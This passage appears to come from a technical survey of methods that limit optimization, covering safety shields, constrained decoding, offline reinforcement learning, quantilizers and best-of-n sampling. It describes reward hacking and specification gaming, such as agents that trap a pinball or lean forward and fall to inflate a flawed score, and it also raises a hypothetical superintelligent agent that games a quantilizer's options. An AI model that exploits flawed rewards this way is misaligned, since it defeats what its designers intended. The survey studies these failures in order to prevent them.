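Masks and replacement performed about equally on the drones, but masks did far better on the other two tasks. Plain PPO did badly at walking partly because each episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded the power limit. Without the limit, plain PPO did only slightly better than the ray mask, so obeying the limit reduced the reward only slightly. A third mask, which copies the discrete method by setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero, was about 170 times slower than plain PPO on the walking task, and Stolz and colleagues left it out of that comparison.

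More recent work tries to intervene without losing as much performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that replacing unsafe actions at random or with a fixed backup ignores later rewards. Its shield simulates the outcomes of the safe actions, and in grid worlds even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path. *X-Safe* (2026) applies masking to robot arms, correcting an unsafe movement along the direction the policy proposed.

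### Grammars and whole outputs

For a language model, a parser can supply the mask. At each step, the parser takes the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. It allows a token only if adding it leaves a text that can still be completed validly. Any finished text is therefore valid, but some texts never finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and that smaller models do so more often.

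Even when masked generation finishes, the resulting text may not be likely under the model. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the model gives every string the same probability. If the model generated strings without a mask and a program discarded the invalid ones, each of the 17 valid strings would have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, since both digits are allowed. After a 0, the mask permits only more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

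*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that, at any single step, masking produces the distribution over the allowed tokens with the lowest KL divergence from the model's own. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that this divergence is ln(1/α), where α is the probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. It is 0.05 nats if α is 95%, and 4.6 nats if α is 1%.

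The distortion compounds across steps because renormalizing divides each surviving probability by that step's α. A complete output's density ratio is therefore the product of 1/α over all its steps. The string 00000 has a ratio of 16 because α is 1/2 at four of its steps, while the other valid strings have a ratio of 1. Masking thus favors the outputs along which it removed the most probability. Unlike top-p, masking sets no upper limit on the ratio, even for a single step.

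Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no", and a model gives 97% to "unclear", 2% to "yes" and 1% to "no". A mask that removes "unclear" makes the answer "yes" two times out of three, and someone reading the completed form can't tell that the model strongly favored a different answer.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives an exact correction, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely, would finish validly after that token, then renormalizes. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the correct probability of 1/17 for starting with 0. Calculating the chance exactly takes too much compute for realistic grammars. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) approximates it from repeated samples, while Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from the parser's internal state. On average, their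 main versions had a KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times lower than masking's. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while the sampling method took up to 20 times as long.

A mask can help or hurt accuracy, and a lower divergence doesn't by itself mean better answers. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can fall significantly when a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that matched the target code helped a small model more than a large one.

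### What the guarantee depends on

A correct shield prevents every violation of its specification, during and after training, whatever the policy has learned. This holds only if the model of the world includes everything that can happen, the sensors are accurate within known bounds, and the system starts in a safe state with the shield on.

If the tank's inflow could reach 3 liters per second, opening the valve when the level is 93 could raise it to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to environments that behave as the abstraction describes. A more cautious designer could allow for an inflow of 10 liters per second, but then the controller could never open the valve when the level is above 69. Krasowski and colleagues give an extreme example of such caution, a car that stands at the side of the road forever. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair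 for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield may also block useful behavior when the environment departs from its assumptions.

Good models are also hard to obtain and computationally demanding to use. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one very general way of computing safe sets for continuous systems is infeasible with more than four state variables. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers seldom know the dynamics that matter for safety, so it estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and shields against the worst case within those ranges. This guarantees, with high confidence but not certainty, that the agent meets the specification with a chosen probability. In *ProSh* (2025), the guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk.

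Some shields allow a little risk by design. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with lava. The shielded agents had a few violations, while the unshielded agent had them throughout training.

An incomplete specification is a more serious problem, because the optimizer can take any action the rule permits. If the designer in the five-action example forbids an action other than E, the system still picks E every time, even though E has a low base probability. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation, the limit based on normal driving stopped self-driving cars from blocking the on-ramps. A rule against collisions wouldn't have stopped them, because a car can block a ramp without hitting anything.

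## Offline reinforcement learning: staying within the data

A program that learns to prescribe treatments can't experiment on patients. It may have only a hospital's records, which list each patient's condition, the treatment, the result and the condition afterward. Offline reinforcement learning has to find a good policy from such records alone, without being given the model of the world that a shield relies on. The *behavior policy* is whatever produced the records, here the doctors' habits, and it serves as the base distribution.

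The simplest way to use the records is *behavioral cloning*, which trains a model to predict the recorded action and then follows its predictions. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the doctors by also using the recorded results.

### How a maximum selects errors

Most offline methods estimate a *value* Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the standard procedure, moves each estimate toward

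r + γ max_b Q(s′, b),

where r is the recorded reward and s′ is the recorded next state. The maximum covers every action b available in s′, including those that nobody took there. For those actions a neural network can only extrapolate from other cases.

Suppose that five treatments are available for a condition and that the doctors used only two of them.

| Treatment | Records | True value | Estimated value |
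|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

The errors for the three untested treatments are −6, −1 and +7, which average zero. Taking the maximum still selects treatment 5, which has the largest error. The estimated value of this condition is therefore 12, although the best treatment is worth 10 and treatment 5 is worth only 5.

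The next update spreads the error. If an earlier treatment always leads to this condition, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.9, its estimate becomes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 9. This estimate is wrong even if the treatment appears in the records hundreds of times. If every update adds a new overestimate of 2 and passes on 90% of the old one, the total error goes from 2 to 3.8 to 5.42 and approaches 20. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 200.

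An agent that could act would try treatment 5, get a poor result and correct its estimate. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, point out that overestimation is useful in that setting, because it leads the agent to explore what it knows least about. Offline, overestimation leads the agent to prefer actions for which it has little or no data, and the agent can't try them to correct its estimates.

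Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem *extrapolation error*. They demonstrated it by training DDPG, a standard algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained side by side on identical data, but only one collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behavior. It soon chose actions the expert didn't take, its value estimates diverged, and it never learned the task.

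A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a different algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The algorithm's estimated values were very high while its actual returns were negative, and adding more expert data didn't close the gap.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

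The remedy that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed is *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which chooses only among actions similar to those in the data. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, it works as follows:

1. A generative model trained on the records proposes n actions that the behavior policy might plausibly take in the current state.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal, by at most a set amount Φ, to raise its estimated value.
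3. The policy takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

During training, BCQ also takes the maximum in its value update over only such proposals, so a badly wrong value for an unfamiliar action is unlikely to affect the estimates. It keeps two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalizes states that the data cover poorly. The method amounts to behavioral cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

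Fujimoto and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a simplified version that stores a separate value for each state and action. If the environment has no randomness, a single record shows exactly where an action leads, so a policy that takes only recorded actions in recorded states has no extrapolation error. If the data also consist of complete runs, the simplified BCQ finds the best such policy, which earns at least as much as the behavior policy from any recorded state. In an environment with randomness, eliminating extrapolation error could require infinitely many records.

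In the experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy on every task. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise, and BCQ did much better than this expert. When the expert's actions had no added noise or randomness, behavioral cloning did best.

### The shared threshold rule

BCQ becomes much simpler when the actions form a list. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a model G to predict the recorded action and keep an action a only if

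G(a | s) / max_b G(b | s) > τ.

The policy then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value. Apart from the strict inequality, the test used to exclude actions is the same one that contrastive decoding and min-p apply to tokens. It serves a similar purpose here, because value estimates are least reliable for actions that are rare in the data. BCQ also applies the test inside every value update, which prevents errors in those estimates from spreading, whereas contrastive decoding applies it only when generating text.

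τ sets the balance between optimization and imitation. At τ = 0 every action passes, so the method is ordinary Q-learning. Near τ = 1 only the most common action passes, so the policy imitates the data. Among the five actions from the start, the method picks C at τ = 0.1, B at τ = 0.5, and A when τ is close to 1.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ with τ = 0.3 on nine Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps per game from a partly trained agent that often acted at random. Standard algorithms generally did worse than this noisy agent. BCQ beat every other method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the same agent without the random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true offline learning.

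A weakness of the rule is that it compares probabilities but ignores how many records there are. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop that sells perishable stock at one of ten prices. When the recorded prices were mostly sensible, discrete BCQ earned 92.0% of the best possible return, cloning earned 96.8%, and an unrestricted method earned 24.7%. Rawat deliberately left a common stabilizing technique out of the unrestricted method, so its figure exaggerates the gap. When 90% of the recorded prices were random, BCQ fell to 25.6%.

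When the data is nearly random, every price is about as common as the most common one, so the test excludes almost nothing. This is a problem because the data held at most 10,000 decisions for 24,800 combinations of situation and price, so most combinations had few records or none.

### Support, lower estimates and falling back

Current methods differ mainly in how they represent the range of recorded behavior and how strictly they keep the policy within that range, according to *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Three older methods show how much these choices matter.

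BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) restricts only the policy's support. In its idealized form, the policy must avoid actions whose probability under the behavior policy is below a fixed number ε, but it can divide its probability among the other actions in any way. Kumar and colleagues argue that a policy that has to resemble the behavior policy's whole distribution can't improve much on poor data. If the data come from nearly random behavior, such a policy must act nearly at random too. They make this objection to the original BCQ, but it doesn't apply to the discrete form, which can put all its probability on any action that passes the test.

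They also prove a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best policy. One part of the bound grows with the distance between the permitted policies and the data, and the other grows as the restriction excludes better policies. Raising ε reduces the first part and increases the second. In practice nobody knows the behavior policy's exact probabilities, so BEAR compares actions sampled from its own policy with actions sampled from a model of the data.

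*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of actions that the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to training that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favors and pushes up the values of recorded ones. If the method stores a separate value for each state and action, each update subtracts

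α × (density ratio − 1)

from an action's estimate, where α sets the strength. Among the five actions, a policy that always picks C has a density ratio of 6.7 there, so the estimate for C drops by 5.7α. For a policy that always picks E, the estimate for E drops by 999α.

The formula raises an estimate when the density ratio is below 1, so CQL can still overrate individual actions. Its theorem guarantees only that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated overall value is no higher than its true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the amount subtracted, averaged over the policy's actions, is α times the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance. CQL therefore acts much like a divergence penalty. In the same paper's tests on two robot tasks, which mixed expert data with random data, CQL did worse as the random share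 grew. In Rawat's shop, by contrast, CQL stayed near 92% however random the prices were, but its α was chosen by search.

Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot offline from its conversations with people, using an explicit KL penalty to keep it near a pretrained language model. The chatbot chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. On Atari, the same approach often did well at first and then failed as its value estimates diverged downward.

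*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB) counts the records for each action. If an action has too few, the new policy keeps the behavior policy's probability for it. The remaining probability goes to whichever action with enough records has the highest estimated value. Suppose the five-action base had produced 1,000 records and SPIBB required at least 100 per action. D, with about 49 records, and E, with about one, would keep their probabilities of 0.049 and 0.001, and C would get the remaining 0.95. Expected harm would be 1, the same as under the base.

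This amounts to a ratio cap of 1 on rarely recorded actions. BCQ would exclude them, but SPIBB only prevents them from becoming more common. SPIBB relies on counting, which is hard when almost every situation is new, as with images or text. Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB out of their Atari comparison partly for this reason.

### What the data have to cover

CQL and SPIBB are both forms of *pessimism*, which treats a shortage of data as a reason to expect less. Jin, Yang and Wang proved a theorem in 2021 that shows what pessimism can achieve. In Rawat's presentation, their method estimates the value of each action from the data, then subtracts

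c √(H³ / N(s, a)),

where H is the number of steps in a run, N(s, a) is the number of records of that action in that state at that step, and c is a constant. In the treatment example, a simplified penalty of 10/√N would take 0.5 off the estimate for treatment 1 and 1 off the estimate for treatment 2. The three untested treatments would get the lowest possible value, so the method would choose treatment 1.

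With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

Σ_h E[ √(1 / N(s_h, a_h)) ],

multiplied by factors that depend on the length of the run and on logarithms. The sum runs over the steps h, and the average is over the states and actions that the *best* policy would visit. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound.

The method's estimates are low enough that the learned policy's true value is at least its estimated value. The method picks the policy with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the best policy's. The best policy's estimate can be below its true value only because of penalties and errors along its own path, so these limit how much worse the learned policy can be. A shortage of data elsewhere doesn't affect this limit, because it only lowers the estimates of policies that go there.

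The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one. To match a particular doctor, a learned policy needs data that cover what that doctor would do and the conditions that would follow, but not every possible treatment.

This condition can be expressed as a single number, the largest ratio of the best policy's *occupancy measure* to the behavior policy's across all pairs of state and action. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair over a whole run. Rawat reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) that the number of samples sufficient for learning is proportional to this ratio. If the ratio is infinite, the best policy does something that never appears in the data, and in the worst case no method can learn to match it.

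In one of Rawat's examples, an owner either keeps or replaces an engine. The best policy replaces engines only at high mileage, and these replacements make up 31.0% of its visits. The recorded owner replaced engines far too early, and only 4.2% of the recorded visits were replacements at high mileage. The largest ratio of the best policy's visit share to the data's is about 7.3, so the data cover the best policy, though not efficiently. Rawat then removed every record of a replacement at high mileage. CQL estimated the value of that action at −2.78, when its true value is 4.31, because pessimism lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions whether they are good or bad.

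### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also help agents perform well when trained on the wrong rewards, though it wasn't designed to. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, replacing the recorded rewards for many agents with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. An agent that maximizes a reversed reward should do as badly as it can. On Hopper, agents trained with one of the algorithms on wrong rewards often did much better than both the behavior policy and a clone of it, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer.

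The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall, and a pessimistic method assigns low value to whatever the data don't cover. To stay within the data, the robot has to stay upright, which is a large part of the task. In their experiments with wrong rewards on Hopper and a walking robot, Li and colleagues also removed the steps that ended a run, so the data didn't include these falls.

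Cloning doesn't have this effect, because it copies one action at a time, including actions that lead to a fall several steps later. A pessimistic value estimate accounts for later steps, much as a shield does when it blocks a state with no safe continuation. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes whatever reward it is given, but only among policies that stay within the data over the long run, so the reward matters little if all of those policies are good.

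The effect disappears when the data also contain poor behavior that continues for a long time. Every recording of HalfCheetah, a running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. With wrong rewards, the algorithms did no better on HalfCheetah than the behavior policy or a clone in most cases. On data from many different policies, they generally did worse than with the true reward. CQL almost completely failed on all the walking robot's datasets. More varied data can therefore do harm when the reward is unreliable, because they give the optimizer more ways to follow that reward.

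So staying within the data can protect against a wrong reward as well as a shortage of data, but only if the recorded behavior is good enough. The result also means that optimization may contribute little to a high benchmark score. Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, which serves the same purpose as testing the one-tenth rule without the contrastive score.

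### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests include tasks on which imitation alone achieves almost nothing. In OGBench, a collection from 2025, simulated robots cross mazes, move cubes and solve puzzles. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) compared nine methods on 50 OGBench tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the methods.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 2.8 |
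| IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions | 23.4 |
| ReBRAC, which penalizes distance from recorded actions | 31.0 |
| FQL, which trains a policy to stay near a generative model of the data | 43.6 |
| DriftQL, the runner-up | 52.3 |
| ReBRAC-v2 | 74.8 |

ReBRAC-v2 maximizes estimated value while several imitation terms pull its actions toward the recorded ones. It averaged 63.7 on six of the tasks. Removing the two terms that measure the distance between its actions and the recorded ones lowered the average to 7.4, and adjusting the strength of the one remaining imitation term raised it only to 18.7. So optimization accounts for most of the gain over cloning, but it works only with a suitable restriction.

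More pessimism didn't always help. ReBRAC-v2 averages four value networks to update its estimates. Using the lowest of the four instead, with everything else unchanged, cut the score by 93.5%, although some runs with other settings did well using the lowest value. The method also has clear failures. It scored 8.3 on a task with two cubes, where the best competitor scored 40.1. It averaged 40.6 on the other 185 tasks in the collection.

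Tarasov and Katzschmann chose the strength of the imitation terms by running 16 settings in the simulator and comparing the results, so this step wasn't offline, although the learning was. A hospital couldn't choose the strength this way, because it would have to test 16 policies on patients, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

### Bad behavior in the data

The guarantees in this section concern errors in value estimates. Under them, the new policy will earn nearly as much *recorded reward* as some policy that the data cover. The proofs make no assumption about whether the recorded behavior was acceptable.

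An offline method can copy a bad habit from some of the data and make it universal. Suppose one doctor in five sends patients home too early, and the recorded reward counts only free beds. Early discharge is a quarter as common as the alternative, so discrete BCQ with τ = 0.1 permits it. The data include many early discharges, so the estimate of their value is accurate, and it is also the highest. The new policy then sends every patient home early, five times as often as the doctors did.

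Li and colleagues warn that offline methods can preserve racial or gender biases in the data, and that relabeling the rewards doesn't easily remove them, because the methods stay near the recorded behavior whatever the labels are. They had more success changing the data. On a set of robot safety tasks, they deleted every step with a recorded safety violation and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized safety methods, with few violations except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. This approach requires that someone has already labeled the violations.

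## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of a base distribution

A quantilizer limits how often a policy may take an action, while a threshold like discrete BCQ's only determines whether the action is permitted. In the hospital example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would have sent at most 40% of patients home early, twice the doctors' rate, instead of all of them.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 for cases in which the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent with the goal of making money on the stock market and no reason to avoid causing a crash.

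A *q-quantilizer* ranks the options by the proxy objective and keeps the best ones until their total base probability reaches q. It then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last option would take the total past q, it counts only the part of that option's probability that fits. At q = 1, it samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that always picks the best-scoring option in the base's support.

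For the five actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is the same as the best policy under a ratio cap of 10. E and D together make up half of the top tenth, and C makes up the rest.

| q | A | B | C | D | E | Expected score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 5.84 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 6.68 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 8.42 | 10 |
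| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 17.2 | 100 |

In every row, expected harm is exactly 1/q times the base's. *Embedded Agency* compares random choice to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple taken is very likely safe. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking tenth of the heap, so if the rotten apple looks good, the quantilizer is ten times as likely to pick it.

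### The bound, and why nothing beats it

Let p(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cutoff have Q(a) = p(a)/q, the action at the cutoff has at most that, and the rest have zero. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

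Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. This holds for every such cost function, so the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only that the base does little harm on average.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. The proof has two steps. First, a policy that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base's for *every* cost function must also keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. Suppose the ratio at some action were higher, and let the cost be 1/p(a) at that action and zero everywhere else. The base's expected cost would be 1, while the policy's would equal its density ratio there, which is above 1/q. (The harm in the five-action example has this form, since 1/0.001 = 1,000, which is why the quantilizer reaches the bound exactly.)

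The second step finds the policy with the highest expected score under that cap. Moving probability from one action to a better-scoring one that is still below its cap raises the expected score. The best policy therefore fills the best-scoring actions to their caps until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a forum introduction to quantilizers, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since the KL penalties in ordinary chatbot training are also meant to keep a policy close to a safe one.

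The theorem also explains why the choice has to be random. Always picking D would give it a density ratio of about 20, so if D were the harmful action, expected harm could be about 20 times the base's. The problem is worse with a continuous range of actions, where each action typically has a base probability of zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that expected harm then has no upper bound under any method that always picks one action, including methods that maximize a weighted sum of score and similarity to demonstrations.

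### Objections to the cutoff

A reader of *Explained Simply* asked whether a superintelligent agent could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The reply there was that a model of the trusted source generates the options, and the agent only picks among them. A thousand versions of E would have to share its base probability of 0.001.

An older worry is that a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option above a set score, might build a maximizer to do its work, because that is a very effective way to pass the threshold. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people in the agent's position would almost never do it, a quantilizer based on their behavior will do it at most 1/q times as often as they would.

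Another reader suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the very top of the ranking, and someone in the thread replied that this lower band would probably contain bad actions too. Among the five actions, a similar cut avoids harm only because the harmful action happens to have the highest score, which the designer doesn't know. Dropping the top 1% and sampling from the next 9% gives C a probability of 0.56, D 0.44 and E none, for a score of 7.44 and no harm. But the ratio cap rises from 10 to 1/0.09, or about 11, so the guarantee is weaker, and the score is also lower than without the cut.

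If the designer knew that the proxy gets worse quickly toward the top, removing the top could be the right choice. A designer who knew exactly how the errors are distributed wouldn't need randomness either, because they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. But a small mistake about the errors can change the calculated percentile a lot. Quantilizing is for designers who can't give their agent well-calibrated beliefs about what people want. An agent with such beliefs should simply maximize, according to *AISC team report*, which covers a 2023 project on the foundations of these methods.

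The theorem doesn't help with the choice of q. If q is too large, most of the remaining options are mediocre, and if it is too small, all of them may be harmful. When only harmful options score well, no value of q avoids both problems. One alternative is to keep every option that scores within, say, 10% of the best. In the five-action example, that leaves only E.

The alternative makes more sense if the score has a maximum that safe plans can reach. For example, an agent asked to make one paperclip, with wire and tools in front of it, gains nothing from an extreme plan. Capping the example's score at 8 would give D and E the same score, and sampling between them in proportion to their base probabilities would pick D 98% of the time. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests setting q from a bound on the proxy's error, so that the agent optimizes less in unfamiliar situations.

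### When unstated effects can be good

Taylor's proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so no action is better than its score suggests. It also requires the base to have a low expected *cost*, not just acceptable results on balance. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and half have −1,000, through long chains of consequences that nobody traces. The base averages zero, but the top tenth by score could still consist entirely of bad actions, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then lose 1,000 every time. MIRI mentions this as one of the weaknesses Taylor identified.

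Carey worked out which policy has the best worst-case performance when the assumption about hidden costs changes. True performance is the sum of an *explicit reward* U, which the agent receives as its score, and an *implicit reward* I, which nobody wrote down. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the implicit reward averages at least −k under them. Teachers may therefore leave something out of their instructions, as long as they show it in their demonstrations. The best policy depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be.

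| Limit on implicit reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | Its expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Full optimization or imitation | Highest score − c, or the base's expected score − k |
| None | Imitation | The base's expected score − k |

Taylor's setting is the first row with c = 0. For the five actions, where k = 1, a 0.1-quantilizer has a guarantee of 8.42 − 10 = −1.58. Imitating the base distribution has a guarantee of 5.84 − 1 = 4.84, and no smaller q does better, because the score rises too slowly to make up for the extra harm. So the best quantilizer can be imitation. A smaller q helps when some fairly common actions score far above the rest. If D scored 40 instead of 8, a 0.05-quantilizer would have a guarantee of about 21, compared with about 6 for imitation.

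The result reverses in the second row, where the designer is assumed to be sure that no action does more than 50 of hidden harm but allows for unlimited hidden benefits. Always picking E would then be worth at least 100 − 50 = 50. A 0.1-quantilizer never takes A or B, but the base's good record might come from hidden benefits of those two actions, while C, D and E each do the full 50 of hidden harm. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore 8.42 − 50 = −41.58, far below the guarantees of both full optimization and imitation.

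If actions can be arbitrarily harmful or beneficial, any policy that departs from the demonstrations can have the same problem, without the floor of −50. The new policy must take some action more often than the base does and another less often. If the first is very harmful and the second very beneficial, the demonstrations can still look fine on average while the new policy's losses can be arbitrarily large.

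Taylor's theorem allows single actions to be arbitrarily costly, as long as the base distribution's average cost is low, but it rules out hidden *benefit*. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mistakenly said that the guarantee requires an upper bound on hidden cost, and the post's author agreed and doubted that useful bounds exist. Assuming no hidden benefit may be reasonable for a narrow task. It is much less plausible for an agent with wide powers, whose ordinary actions could turn out far better or far worse than anyone expects, and for such an agent only imitation has a guarantee.

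Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, obtain a different guarantee by counting bad states instead of averaging their harm. In their example of a corrupt state, a robot receives inflated rewards in the shower. Their agent finds all the states whose observed reward is at least some level δ and picks one uniformly at random. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and at most 5 of them are corrupt, the true reward averages at least 0.9 × 95/100 = 0.855, even if the corrupt states are worth nothing. The argument requires that true reward never fall below zero and that uncorrupted high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

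### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with a deliberately flawed score. In each game, one agent learned to maximize the score by reinforcement learning, and another learned to imitate recorded human play by behavioral cloning. The quantilizers also used behavioral cloning, but only on the best-scoring fraction q of the recordings. Carey reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

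- **Mountain Car** has a car in a valley that should reach the finish line quickly. The score was how far right the car was at each step. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish. The data were 901 human runs.
- **Hopper**, the one-legged robot, should stay up and move forward. The score was its average forward lean at the ankle. The optimizer leaned forward and fell over. The data were 3,835 runs.
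- **Video Pinball** used the ordinary game score, but the true reward subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The optimizer trapped the ball. The data were 380 runs.

The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three games, although the theory did not guarantee this in any of them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong, because imitation was one of the baselines.

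The pattern also differs from what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only game of the three in which the implicit reward has an upper bound (it is zero when the ball is never trapped), so it should have suited quantilizers best. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The quantilizer has access to only a sample of the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the policy it is supposed to copy.

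Both errors probably get worse as q shrinks. The top 1% of the recordings is about 38 runs in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't even reliably raise the game score, so the method failed at the optimization itself. Hopper had the most data, and its score did correlate with good performance among the human players, whose better runs leaned forward more. This explanation is plausible, but three games and five training runs per setting are too few to establish it.

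### Best-of-n sampling

A method similar to quantilization is widely used with language models. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Meta, for example, used answers chosen this way to train Llama 2 further. *Quantilization*, a forum reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something people can build, which is too pessimistic for language models.

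Best-of-n has a ratio cap of n. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the base's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of returning an answer y, if no two answers have the same score:

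F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the base probability of scoring no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the base probability of scoring strictly lower. For the five actions and n = 10, E gets 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 0.01.

| Action | 0.1-quantilizer | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.001 |
| B | 0 | 0.106 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.491 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.391 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.00996 |
| Expected score | 8.42 | 8.21 |
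| Expected harm | 10 | 9.96 |

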